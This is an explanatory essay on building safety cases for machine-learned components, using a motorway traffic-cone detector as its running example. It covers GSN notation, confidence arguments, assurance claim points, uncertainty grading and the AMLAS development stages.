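# Safety Cases for Learned Components: Justifying Context, Evidence and Inference, and Updating Confidence in Operation

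## What a safety case is, and why learned components are hard to argue for

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The people who build a railway signal, an infusion pump or a driving function write down what they claim about its safety, why they believe the claim, and which tests, analyses and records they rely on. Someone else then decides whether the case is good enough. A safety case is one kind of assurance case, which can argue for any property, such as security.

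*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Many industries have since adopted them. The main alternative is prescriptive certification, in which a regulator sets a process and assumes that a firm following it will produce the necessary evidence. A safety case gives the developer more freedom to choose methods, but the developer has to explain why those methods show that this product is safe in this use.

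### Who writes it, who judges it and what depends on it

Roles in preparing and reviewing a safety case differ between industries. In British defence procurement, for example, contractors and Ministry of Defence staff both generate the material, according to the ministry's procedure *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024). A named person oversees the documents, qualified staff write them, and independent specialists review them where necessary. If the system needs approval from outside the project, a regulator or certification authority accepts or rejects the case.

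Several decisions depend on the result: whether to let users try the equipment, whether to start production, and whether to bring the equipment into service. At each point, the project produces a safety case report, which summarises the argument and evidence so far. The safety case itself is all the material behind the report, and it may be kept in several places. A project may pass a milestone with incomplete safety information if it limits how people use the equipment. The ministry then expects the responsible official to consider how users will learn of the limits, how the project will enforce them, and whether several limits could interact and make things worse.

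The ministry's minimum contents for a safety case include evidence that the system meets its safety requirements and evidence that those requirements are valid, meaning they come from thorough analysis and correspond to the system as built. For a pressure relief valve, the requirements are fairly short, and most of the work goes into showing that the valve meets them. For a component that recognises objects in camera images, it is hard even to say what the requirements should be.

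### Drawing the argument

Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram so that a reviewer can see what supports each claim. A common notation for this is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its current rules are in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by users from industry and universities. GSN has six core elements.

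| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that connects a claim to its sub-claims |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Information needed to interpret a claim or a strategy |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support |
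| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The author's reason for using a claim or a strategy |

Two kinds of arrow join them. An arrow with a solid head means "supported by" and runs from a goal to a sub-goal, a strategy or a solution, or from a strategy to a goal. An arrow with a hollow head means "in context of" and runs from a goal or a strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. The arrows must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

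The diagram for an imaginary industrial press has a goal at the top, which is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in its workshop. A solid arrow leads down to a strategy, which is to argue over each hazard in turn. A hollow arrow leads from the strategy to a context element beside it, which lists the two identified hazards. Solid arrows lead from the strategy to a sub-goal for each hazard: that the press is sufficiently unlikely to close on an operator's hand, and that it is sufficiently unlikely to throw out broken parts. A circle under the hand-injury goal refers to a fault tree, an analysis that works backwards from a hazard to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. The goal about broken parts has nothing beneath it yet, so its author marks it with a small hollow diamond, the sign for an undeveloped claim.

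In drawing the argument this way, the author asserts that the two sub-claims, if true, are enough to establish the top claim. This holds only if the list contains every hazard that matters, and a list of *identified* hazards may not. The author can state the missing step as an assumption, for instance that the list covers all credible hazards, so that a reviewer who doubts it knows what to challenge. Reviewers can challenge every other link too, because each is a claim that some context, evidence or inference is good enough. The working group states explicitly that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

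### What changes when the behaviour comes from training

In conventional software, an engineer can usually trace a requirement to the code that implements it and test that code against the requirement. Engineers can't do this with a learned component, because its behaviour is determined by numerical parameters that no engineer wrote. Developers collect labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs fit the examples well.

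One reason for working this way is that nobody can write the specification. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, point out that "pedestrian" is an emergent phenomenon in an image made of pixel values, a concept at a different level of meaning that is hard to deduce from the pixels. Even a traffic cone, which is manufactured to a more or less standard shape, is hard to specify. It can be filthy, tipped over, half hidden behind a barrier or a dozen pixels high, and no list of pixel conditions covers all these cases while excluding orange buckets.

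Burton and Herd relate the problem to the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. The gap widens as the system and its surroundings become more complex, and as decisions pass from a person who understands the situation to a machine that does not understand it in the same way. The data fill part of the gap, and Burton and Herd treat the selected datasets as an implicit specification. A developer whose images contain no overturned cones has therefore in effect specified nothing about them.

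Models that learn from samples also make errors. A model may react unpredictably to an event unlike anything in its training data, or give different outputs for two nearly identical inputs. One also can't assume that the model's own score is accurate, since a detector that reports 0.9 for "cone" is not necessarily right nine times in ten. A claim that the component always behaves correctly is therefore false, and the safety case has to argue for a weaker claim.

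Burton and Herd express the strict version as a contract: for every input *i* that satisfies the assumptions *A* about the operating domain and the surrounding system, the output *M(i)* of the model must satisfy the guarantees *G*. They then relax it to a condition on probability, which one can write as

P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) ≥ AC

where *AC* is the acceptance criterion, here the lowest success rate that counts as acceptably safe. The probability is taken over inputs as they actually occur in operation, and that is where the trouble lies, because for something as open as road traffic nobody knows this distribution fully.

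Suppose a hypothetical detector misses 1% of cones by day and 10% at night. On a test set with 90% daytime images, it misses 1.9% of cones. If the road authority works mostly after dark and 70% of cones appear at night, the same detector misses 7.3%. The test result was accurate, but for a different mix of conditions. Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated and the actual failure rate the assurance gap. More test images with the same mix would reduce the statistical error, but not the part of the gap caused by the difference in conditions. To close that part, the developer also needs reasons to believe that the test set resembles the conditions on the road.

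The assumptions in a safety case can fit the system's conditions of use at first but not later. The surroundings change, developers adapt the system to new tasks, and experience in the field uncovers conditions that nobody had considered. Valves also change over time, but engineers know roughly how they age. For a learned component, the assumptions can become false even if no part of the system has changed since approval.

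Burton and Herd report a continuing debate about whether a convincing safety argument is possible for complex functions such as camera-based obstacle detection, and they find no industry consensus on which evaluation methods suffice. They also cite earlier work in which Burton and colleagues built a convincing case for a learned function. That function was simple, and the team could establish the relevant properties of the model and its environment with high certainty. This suggests that the main difficulty comes from using learning where the task and environment are too open to describe, rather than from learning itself.

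### Hazards without faults

Vehicle safety engineers have traditionally looked for faults, such as a broken sensor, a short circuit or a software bug. But a vehicle can fail to detect a cone even when the camera, the computer and the program all work as built. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addresses such cases in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. ISO (2022) notes that systems free of faults can still behave hazardously, and that this is particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning. Three of the standard's terms recur throughout the literature on learned components.

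A *specification insufficiency* (in ISO's wording, an insufficiency of specification) is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some condition on the road activates it. ISO's example is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour in the same way, such as a sensor's limited range or too little computing power. Both definitions also cover an inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep when they should be supervising the car.

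The *triggering condition* is the condition that activates the weakness. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The inaccurate perception is the performance insufficiency, and the triggering condition is whatever made the system misread the sign, perhaps a bend that put it straight ahead of the car. The weakness was present on every earlier trip but caused no harm until that condition occurred.

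A cone detector would have a specification insufficiency if its developers specified cones as upright objects and a road crew marked a lane with flat plates instead. It would have a performance insufficiency if the network could not pick out cones that fill only a few pixels, and it might then react too late when the vehicle approaches fast. Low sun behind the cones, or a lorry that hides half of them, would be a triggering condition. With learned components, the line between specification and performance can blur, since a network may perform poorly on some kind of cone because the training images don't include it. Burton and Herd count insufficient data as a form of specification insufficiency, in keeping with their view of datasets as an implicit specification.

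Under ISO's approach, the developer tries to find as many triggering conditions as possible and make them safe, leaving as few unknown as possible. For a learned component, the known conditions are inputs that people have seen expose a weakness. The unknown ones include inputs that nobody thought to put into the training or test set, which testing cannot directly count.

### A detector of traffic cones

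*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses an example small enough to follow in full, a Construction Zone Assist function meant to reliably detect construction sites on motorways. These sites are hard for a machine to handle because their layout is unpredictable, with irregular lanes, temporary signs, and fixed and moving obstacles, including heavy machinery and workers. The function's perception module includes a camera-based cone detector built on YOLOv8, a widely used neural network for finding objects in images. The detector takes in an image and returns a box around each cone it finds. It found just under 96% of the cones in its test data.

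Cones mark where the open lane ends. If the detector misses enough of them, the function may fail to recognise the site or may put its edge in the wrong place, and the car could keep its speed or steer into a closed lane where people are at work. A single miss will often matter less, because the neighbouring cones still trace the line, but it matters a good deal if that cone is the only one in front of an open trench. In ISO's terms a missed cone is an *output insufficiency*, a shortcoming in what one element delivers. It can cause hazardous vehicle behaviour by itself or together with shortcomings elsewhere. The tolerable number of misses therefore has to come from an analysis of the whole vehicle, including what the planner does with an incomplete row of cones and how far away the cones are when the detector first finds them.

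Herd, Heinemann and colleagues tested the detector in simulated construction sites under different environmental conditions, using the open driving simulator CARLA and a software platform for autonomous vehicles from their institute, Fraunhofer IKS in Munich. In one scene the detector got several cones wrong, probably because of the way the cones stood and hid one another, which would make occlusion a triggering condition. The researchers could count misses exactly because the simulator supplies the true position of every cone in every frame, which is not available to a car on a real motorway. But Burton and Herd warn that synthetic data may differ from the target environment in fidelity or distribution, so a developer who relies on it must also argue that the difference does not matter.

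## How the notation separates context, evidence and inference

Many safety cases put two kinds of claim into one diagram. Some concern risk on the road, such as the claim that the cone detector finds enough cones. Others concern how far a reader can trust the argument, such as the claim that simulator results are credible. In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed separating the two kinds in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, and Burton and Herd later applied the scheme to machine learning.

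### Two arguments instead of one

Hawkins and colleagues start from the fact that evidence and arguments are both imperfect. In their main example, software testing, a program can pass its tests even though the test cases missed part of the safety requirements, covered too little of the code, or relied on a wrong rule for telling a pass from a failure. The testers may also have departed from the procedure or tested a different version of the software, and errors can enter the results before anyone analyses them. Any such gap in knowledge that rules out full confidence is an *assurance deficit*. Every safety case has some, so its author has to find them and show that the rest of the case can tolerate them.

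At the time, authors usually dealt with all this inside the safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues complain that this leads authors to include anything that might bear on safety, "just in case". The argument becomes long and rambling, and readers lose track of how a given item relates to any hazard. The length also makes it easy for an author to leave out a necessary step and for a reviewer to miss a weak one. The 2009 Nimrod review, an inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft, had already raised many of these problems.

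Their remedy is to write two arguments. The *safety argument* contains only claims about the system, its parts or their properties, and each claim must have a direct role in the causal chain leading to a hazard. A test report may appear there as a solution or as context, but claims about how well the testers did their work belong in the *confidence argument*, which gives the reasons for believing the safety argument.

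The claim that the cone detector finds enough cones in rain to keep the car out of the closed lane belongs in the safety argument. The claim that two people independently checked the labels on the rainy test images belongs in the confidence argument, because the check does not change how safe the car is, only how much we know about its safety.

The distinction is less clear for a learned component than for a valve. Labels on test images affect only what we know about the detector, whereas labels on training images also affect what it does. A claim about training labels therefore arguably belongs in the safety argument, even though it describes how people worked. Burton and Herd put their claims about datasets in the main argument.

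### Assertions belong to the links

However disciplined it is, a safety argument depends on assertions that it does not itself defend. Hawkins and colleagues sort them into three kinds.

An *asserted inference* is the assertion that the sub-claims, if true, are enough to conclude the parent claim. The inference is seldom a proof. Most safety arguments are inductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are probably true, the parent claim is supposed to be probably true as well.

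An *asserted context* is the assertion that context or an assumption is trustworthy and appropriate where the argument uses it. A list of a pump's failure modes that is right for a hospital ward might be wrong for an ambulance, where movement shakes the pump. An *asserted solution* is the assertion that an item of evidence is trustworthy and sufficient for the claim above it.

Each of these assertions is about how two boxes in the diagram relate, so it belongs to the arrow that joins them. A test report is neither true nor false, but the step from the report to the claim above it can be right or wrong. A reader can reject that step and still accept the claim for other reasons. Suppose a developer cites one simulator report under two claims, that the detector finds cones in the simulator and that it finds cones on a real motorway. The developer has made two assertions, and the assertion that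 the report supports the motorway claim needs far more defence.

Hawkins and colleagues draw a small, named black rectangle on the arrow to show where such a defence applies. This is an *assurance claim point* (ACP), and each one has its own piece of the confidence argument. When a strategy argues over every hazard on a list, the link from the top claim to the strategy gets one ACP and the link from the strategy to the list gets another. They need separate treatment because whether the list is complete doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is good.

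Reviewers need the same care when they raise a doubt. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that people easily challenge valid evidence when they should challenge its use. If a reviewer rejects a sound test report, nobody can tell which other claims that cite it should also be rejected.

### What goes into a confidence argument

Hawkins and colleagues provide outlines with blanks, called patterns, for writing the argument behind an ACP. Under the claim that there is sufficient confidence in an inference, the author has to support three further claims:

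1. There is credible support for the inference.
2. The author has identified its assurance deficits.
3. The deficits that remain are acceptable.

The support usually consists of claims about the work behind the safety case, such as the quality of test plans, development tools or version control. The person writing the case keeps breaking these claims down until no reasonable observer would deny that the cited document counts in their favour. A document can meet this modest standard without being nearly enough to establish the claim, so the other two parts of the pattern matter a great deal.

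A deficit, in this account, is a gap where the author has presented no evidence. Filling it might produce more support or counter-evidence. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a claim that a piece of code will always return a value. If nobody has analysed the paths that the program can take, one of them could contain an endless loop, although the missing analysis is not evidence that one does. The author should then ask how likely the analysis would be to find one. Listing the deficits limits the search for counter-evidence, which could otherwise go on indefinitely and in every direction.

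For each remaining deficit, the pattern then requires the author to argue that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, that the safety argument is not very sensitive to the deficit because other arguments and evidence would still hold, or both. For learned components, the author will often have to rely on the second argument. A developer can rarely say that scenes in which a cone detector fails are unlikely to exist, but may be able to say that the car would slow down anyway because a digital map also lists the roadworks.

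For an asserted solution, the author applies the whole pattern twice, once for trustworthiness and once for appropriateness. Trustworthiness means freedom from flaws, in that the testers followed the procedure on the right version and nobody altered the results. Appropriateness means that this kind of evidence, used here, supports this particular claim. Hawkins and colleagues separate the two because trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, and having to write about both makes an author consider both. A machine learning team can use logs and version numbers to show that a test ran exactly as planned without giving any reason to think that the test images resemble the road.

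An author who finds a deficit too large to accept can treat it in four ways. The cone detector examples in this table are invented.

| Treatment | Example from Hawkins and colleagues | Possible use for the cone detector |
|---|---|---|
| Change the design | Add a hardware backup when it is impractical to show that the software has the necessary properties | Make the car slow down wherever a map lists roadworks |
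| Change the operation | Limit the conditions of use | Allow the function only in daylight |
| Change the safety argument | Add an independent source of evidence | Add tests with real cones on a closed track |
| Add evidence to the confidence argument | Increase the coverage of software tests | Have a second team relabel a sample of the test images |

Changing the design or the operation limits the harm an unknown weakness can do, whereas more evidence only reduces our ignorance of the weakness and may be unfavourable.

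No project removes every deficit, and most could keep gathering evidence forever. Hawkins and colleagues propose that the safety case author stop when the effort spent on a deficit is in proportion to its risk. Experts estimate that risk from the likelihood of events that would make the assertion false and the damage a false assertion would do to the safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues keep these judgements qualitative and leave quantifying them to people who see a further benefit in it.

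### The design document of an insulin pump

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a hypothetical insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The safety argument supports this claim by considering each of five hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and an allergic reaction to the pump's materials.

This part of the diagram has five ACPs. One is for the inference from the five hazards to the top claim, which the paper considers simple to defend because arguing over hazards is a widely accepted strategy. The other four are for pieces of context: the design documents, the list of hazards, the description of patients and places of use, and the definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use".

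They work out the ACP for the design documents in most detail. If the documents do not describe the pump accurately, the argument may not apply to the real pump. For this ACP, they adapt the solution pattern from Hawkins and colleagues, who give no separate pattern for context such as these documents.

They consider two deficits under trustworthiness: the word processor might have corrupted the text, or the safety case might cite the wrong version. They develop only the first. To support the absence of counter-evidence, they note that nobody has reported such defects in the field. To support low sensitivity, they point out that engineers also test and analyse the finished pump, which would reveal a mistake in the document.

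The deficit under appropriateness is that a patient might alter the pump, in which case even an accurate document would no longer describe the device in use. The argument against there being counter-evidence is that the patients are generally responsible and nobody has reported tampering. The argument for low sensitivity is that the pump checks its own readings for consistency, would very probably detect the change, and would sound an alarm.

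In both instances the argument about sensitivity seems stronger. A lack of reports means little unless people would have noticed the problem and reported it, and a patient who has modified a medical device has some reason to keep quiet. But the strength of an argument about sensitivity depends on other parts of the case. If engineers derived the pump's tests from the same faulty document, the tests could repeat the fault instead of exposing it. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want the confidence argument for the whole case to address whether apparently separate lines of argument share a deficit.

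Separating context from inference is also useful one level further down in the example. The argument that the pump will not deliver too much insulin at mealtimes divides infusions into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not. This inference needs little justification, since every infusion must be one or the other. The context, which has to define "commanded", is harder to get right. Some pumps accept instructions over Bluetooth, and an attacker could send one. If the definition does not settle whether the resulting infusion counts as commanded, the engineers working on each sub-claim may assume that the other team has covered it, and a reviewer who checked only the logic would not notice the gap.

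### How current standards record the three assertions

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group added ACPs to GSN in Version 3 (May 2021). It made one change to the original proposal, allowing an ACP on a solution or context element as well as on a link. An ACP on an element concerns confidence in the document or data itself, and an ACP on a link concerns confidence in its use at that point. In the working group's version of the insulin pump example, the ACP on the context element covers whether the design documents are trustworthy, and the ACP on the link covers whether they are appropriate.

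I think this improves economy as much as clarity, because whether a word processor has corrupted a document does not depend on the claim that cites it.

 The author can settle that question once and then argue appropriateness afresh for each use.

The working group also treats the support for a claim as indivisible. If a goal has two sub-goals, the ACP belongs on the link from the goal to its strategy. An ACP on one branch below the strategy would be ambiguous. Several items of evidence under one claim share a single ACP. The confidence argument behind an ACP can be a paragraph of text, a goal in the same diagram or a goal in a separate module.

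The Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards consortium, publishes the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM), a data model that different tools can use to store and exchange assurance cases. In SACM, every link is an object with a type, and three of the types correspond closely to the three assertions. In version 2.3, OMG points out that users are making an assertion when they declare an inference or declare that evidence supports a claim.

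GSN has only two kinds of arrow for these three relationships, so the translation of each arrow depends on what it connects. This table combines the translation rules in SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* with the definitions from Hawkins and colleagues.

| Assertion | What the author asserts | Link in GSN | Relationship in SACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted context | The context or assumption is trustworthy and appropriate here | Hollow arrow to a context or an assumption | AssertedContext |
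| Asserted solution | The evidence is trustworthy and sufficient for this claim | Solid arrow from a goal to a solution | AssertedEvidence |
| Asserted inference | The sub-claims, if true, are enough for the parent claim | Solid arrow from a goal to sub-goals, directly or through a strategy | AssertedInference |

Translating GSN into SACM reverses the arrows, which run from a claim to its support in GSN and from the support to the claim in SACM. A GSN strategy, which is a box that the arrows pass through, becomes a note that is attached to the relationship and explains the reasoning.

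A newer edition, OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), is a September 2026 beta of version 2.4. OMG provides it for information only and tells users who need to comply to follow the formal version. OMG contributors have proposed adding a "defeated" status for claims and relationships in 2.4. An inference would then mean that if the premise is undefeated, so is the conclusion. Other proposals would let several assessors record different judgements of the same case and mark gaps where they think something is missing. This would help a project track who doubts which link, though people would still have to decide whether the doubt is justified.

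### Grading the doubt that remains

Two serious deficits can need quite different treatment. Burton and Herd grade the uncertainty in an assertion on two scales. One scale, from Dow (2012), has levels that describe what is uncertain. The examples in this table are invented.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself, measured by its variance | Random camera noise makes the detector find a cone in one frame and miss it in the next |
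| 2 | How strongly the evidence supports the claim, measured as 1 − *p*, where *p* is the degree of belief in the claim given the evidence | The detector found 960 of 1,000 cones, so its true rate is probably between 95% and 97%, if the cones are a fair and independent sample |
| 3 | Whether the relevant evidence is complete | The test set contains no wet nights |
| 4 | Whether we understand how the system and its surroundings work | Nobody knows which features of a scene make cones hard to find, so nobody can list the images that are missing |

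Levels 1 and 2 concern the integrity of the evidence, which statistics can express. Level 3 concerns the validity of the evidence. At level 4, reliable numbers are no longer possible, so people have to rely on qualitative judgement.

The other scale, from Bradley and Drechsler (2014), grades how hard the judgement is. *Certainty* means full knowledge of the real system. *Mild* uncertainty means there is enough information for a precise judgement, such as a correct probability. *Severe* uncertainty means there is only enough for a partial or imprecise judgement, and *ignorance* means there is too little for any judgement. The scales combine, so level 2 uncertainty can be mild or severe depending on the width of the confidence interval.

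Burton and Herd reserve high confidence for arguments whose assertions have only mild uncertainty at all four levels. A narrow interval for the cone detector would meet this standard at level 2 but would not show that it is met at levels 3 and 4.

One example applies the scales to a neural network that recognises pedestrians. The evidence that engineers have defined the possible inputs well enough has a level 4 weakness, with severe uncertainty and possibly ignorance, because nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like. The inference from a set of measured properties, such as robustness to noise, to the safety of the network has a level 3 problem, because the set may omit a property that matters.

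All three assertions are hard to justify for a monitor that looks for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training and test data. The context is doubtful because engineers cannot define unfamiliar inputs without first defining familiar ones. Evidence that the monitor works is hard to get because unfamiliar inputs are rare. The inference that the monitor makes the network safer is uncertain because engineers do not know how many of the network's errors come from unfamiliar inputs.

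These grades are expert judgements, and two assessors could easily disagree about them. Burton and Herd also apply the scales unevenly, grading some assertions only by level and others only by severity. The grades are still useful for choosing a treatment, since more test images of the same kind help mainly at level 2. For the pedestrian network, Burton and Herd suggest restricting the environment, requiring the network to detect all obstacles rather than only people, and collecting more observations in operation. The first two make the safety case less dependent on knowledge that nobody has.

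### Whether the confidence argument should be separate

McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), writing from experience at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial systems, doubt that a separate confidence argument is necessary. In their view, set out in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, an author should always state why a strategy is valid in the circumstances. If readers have good reason to be confident in this justification and in every premise, including the supporting evidence, they automatically have confidence in the conclusion, and a separate argument would add nothing.

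McGeorge and Glomsrud also want less material for practical reasons. They observe that assurance cases in industry easily become too rigorous and fill up with detail about work processes, project plans and methods of analysis. They recommend using arguments only for argumentation. Where a field has an established method, they say the author should cite it, justify its use for the task at hand, and present its results as evidence.

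This works well when an established method exists. A naval architect can cite a recognised way of calculating a hull's strength and briefly explain why it applies. For learned components, there is little agreement on which evaluation methods suffice, so the justification would have to be a substantial argument with its own evidence. Standard GSN does not allow this, because a support arrow cannot start from a justification. An author must therefore support the justification either in a sub-claim, which brings back the mixed argument that Hawkins and colleagues complained about, or outside the safety argument, which amounts to a confidence argument.

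Confidence in each part of a safety case does not automatically justify confidence in the whole. Two test campaigns may each look convincing alone, even though both used images from the same careless labelling firm. Small doubts at many links can also add up to a large one, however one calculates the total. A careful reviewer might notice either problem without a separate confidence argument, but an overall one gives the author an obvious place to deal with them.

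Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, takes a position in between. He agrees that claims about confidence should leave the main argument, but he accepts ACPs only for evidence. He thinks an ACP on an inference confuses a claim, which is a statement that can be true or false, with a justification, which is a warrant for moving from some statements to another. He also rejects ACPs on context because he thinks a context box should only explain what a term means, which leaves nothing to be confident about. Other specialists read context boxes differently.

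Rushby would still address a doubtful hazard list, but he would rather see any factual claim in it stated as an assumption or a further premise. For the cone detector, "motorway" could then be a defined term, and the statement that drivers will use the function only on motorways would be a premise that needs support. This makes the logic tidier and prevents an author from hiding a factual claim inside a definition. The same factual questions remain, however, including whether the premises cover everything that matters. The dispute is therefore mostly about where to put the answers, and a project could follow either convention as long as its reviewers know which one it has chosen.

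The number of claims that separate arguments require is a more serious worry. The two levels of the insulin pump example already have ten ACPs, three on inferences and seven on context, before any test results are cited. Completing the patterns, with three claims for each inference and six for each piece of context, would produce 51 claims to support and still leave four of the five hazards unaddressed. Hawkins and colleagues report that in their preliminary experience separation made arguments clearer and the core safety argument smaller. They do not report that the whole safety case became smaller, and it may well have become larger.

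They accept that a large project may not be able to argue for confidence in every assertion, so they give priority to assertions in the arguments that matter most for reducing risk, and take care over what to leave out. For the cone detector, the assertion that the test images resemble real roadworks at night would have much higher priority than an assertion about a word processor.

Setting priorities in this way means judging which links matter before anyone has examined them closely, so an assertion that everyone takes for granted may be left out. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group expects a confidence argument behind every ACP, so an author who decides to skip a link leaves its arrow unmarked. Unless the author records the reason, a reviewer cannot tell from the diagram whether the author judged the link minor or overlooked it.

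## Laying out the safety argument for a learned component

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd start the safety argument from a contract between assumptions and guarantees. The contract states what the developer promises and under which conditions, and the rest of the argument has to show that the promise holds. "The cone detector is safe" is a poor top claim, because a detector does no harm by itself and no test result could refute the claim.

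### The top claim as a contract

The strict contract is A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)) for every input *i*, where the arrow means "implies". If an input violates the assumptions *A*, the developer promises nothing about the output. The developer defends a relaxed version of this contract, in which the guarantees *G* hold often enough to meet the acceptance criterion.

Burton and Herd draw this claim at the top of a GSN diagram as goal G1 (the G marks a goal, not a guarantee). Context boxes beside it give the component's function and safety requirements, including the allowed failure rate. A requirement might be to locate hazardous objects to within 20 cm, with a limit on how often the error may be larger. Two assumptions describe the operating environment and the rest of the system, such as the quality of the sensor readings. A third assumption is that a separate argument covers hardware faults and ordinary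 software bugs.

A contract for the cone detector could look like this. All its figures are invented for illustration.

| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| *A*, surroundings | Motorway roadworks in daylight or at dusk, without snow or dense fog, with standard cones that may be standing or lying down |
| *A*, rest of the vehicle | A speed of at most 90 km/h, a clean and calibrated camera, and a tracker that combines detections from successive frames |
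| *G*, finding cones | The detector puts a box around every cone within 100 m that is at least half visible |
| *G*, false alarms | The detector puts no box where there is no cone |
| Allowed failures | Misses for 5% of the cones in a frame on average, and false alarms in 1% of frames |

The distance at which the detector must find a cone depends on the vehicle's speed, its braking and the delay before it brakes. At 90 km/h a car covers 25 m each second. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 78 m to stop, and a delay of 0.8 seconds before braking adds 20 m, for a total of 98 m. If the detector first finds a cone at 60 m, the car can't stop before reaching it, however accurate the bounding box is.

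The failure rate is harder to derive. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through an example for stop signs. It starts with the number of missed signs that would be acceptable per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and the number of signs the car will pass in that distance. The camera records each sign in many frames, so the paper then considers how many of those frames the detector must find the sign in. The resulting requirement is to detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 m.

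A per-frame limit on misses controls the risk only if we know how the misses are distributed across frames. Suppose the tracker accepts a cone that appears in at least three of five frames. If the detector misses 5% of cones independently in each frame, the tracker loses about 0.12% of them. But a cone behind another tends to stay hidden as the car approaches. If the detector misses the same 5% of cones in every frame, the tracker loses the full 5%, about forty times as many. A contract for this detector should therefore also limit repeated misses of the same cone.

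The conditions in the contract need as much scrutiny as the numbers. The developer promises to find only cones that are at least half visible, which leaves the hardest cases out of the failure count. The car can still drive into a closed lane because it missed a cone that was three-quarters hidden. The vehicle's safety case therefore has to include an argument that the neighbouring cones, another sensor or a lower speed will deal with such cases.

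### Arguing over the causes of failure

Burton and Herd support G1 by arguing that the developer has identified how and why the component can fall short, and has either reduced these weaknesses or limited their effects. They divide this argument into five claims, G2 to G6. Where they describe an activity rather than a document, the table lists a record the activity would produce.

| Claim | Sub-claim | Typical evidence |
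|---|---|---|
| G2: specification | G2.1: The team has defined the possible inputs well enough to derive requirements and select data | A standard vocabulary for describing road scenes |
| | G2.2: The requirements on the model are complete and consistent with those on the component | A safety analysis of the properties that the model needs |
| | G2.3: The team knows the model's limits well enough to keep the whole system safe | Test results that show where performance falls short |
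| G3: data | G3.1: The datasets are a suitable selection from the possible inputs | An analysis of which conditions the images cover |
| | G3.2: The labels and other metadata are accurate enough | A check of randomly chosen labels |
| G4: design | G4.1: The type of model and the system design are capable of meeting the requirements | Benchmarks for similar tasks |
| | G4.2: The training methods reduce weaknesses that matter for safety | Records of tuning and of checks for overfitting |
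| | G4.3: Other parts of the design limit the effects of remaining errors | The share of errors that a plausibility check catches |
| | G4.4: Performance during development carries over to the vehicle | Tests on the vehicle's own computer |
| G5: measured performance | G5.1: The component meets its safety requirements in tests | Tests on carefully selected data |
| | G5.x: The model has each further property that safety depends on, such as robustness to noise | Formal verification around sample inputs |
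| G6: operation | G6.1: Technical measures detect and limit weaknesses that emerge in use | Trials of a monitor for changes in the inputs |
| | G6.2: Procedures resolve such weaknesses | A procedure for restricting use and releasing updates |

A team will go back and forth between these claims. If tests under G5 show that the cone detector misses cones lying on their side, the team has to do a safety analysis to find out why. It might then add a requirement under G2, more images under G3 or a plausibility check under G4. If the team still cannot meet the requirements, in Burton and Herd's approach it renegotiates them with the people responsible for the whole system. A second sensor that also looks for obstacles could justify a less demanding contract for the camera.

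Under G2.3, the developers have to write down what the model does badly. The engineers who design the car's planner need to know, for example, that the detector overlooks fallen cones, so that they can compensate for it. G6.2 includes a related requirement to show that an update that improves one property has not made another unacceptably worse. For instance, a network retrained on night images may lose some accuracy by day.

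### Following the stages of development

The University of York's method arranges the argument in the order in which a team works. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, and Paterson and colleagues describe a later version in their journal article. AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples before it is used. Each of its six stages has a GSN pattern with blanks, which the team fills with references to its own documents, so it builds the argument as it develops the component.

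| Stage | Central claim | Step in the stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment | Require detection in 95% of frames within 80 m |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the model are a valid translation of those on the component | Require a mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
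| 3. Data | The data for developing and verifying the model are sufficient | Add synthetic images because too few show heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | The development of the model is sufficient | Choose the candidate with the best balance of missed and false signs |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in development | Measure how much fog the model tolerates |
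| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the system | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer |

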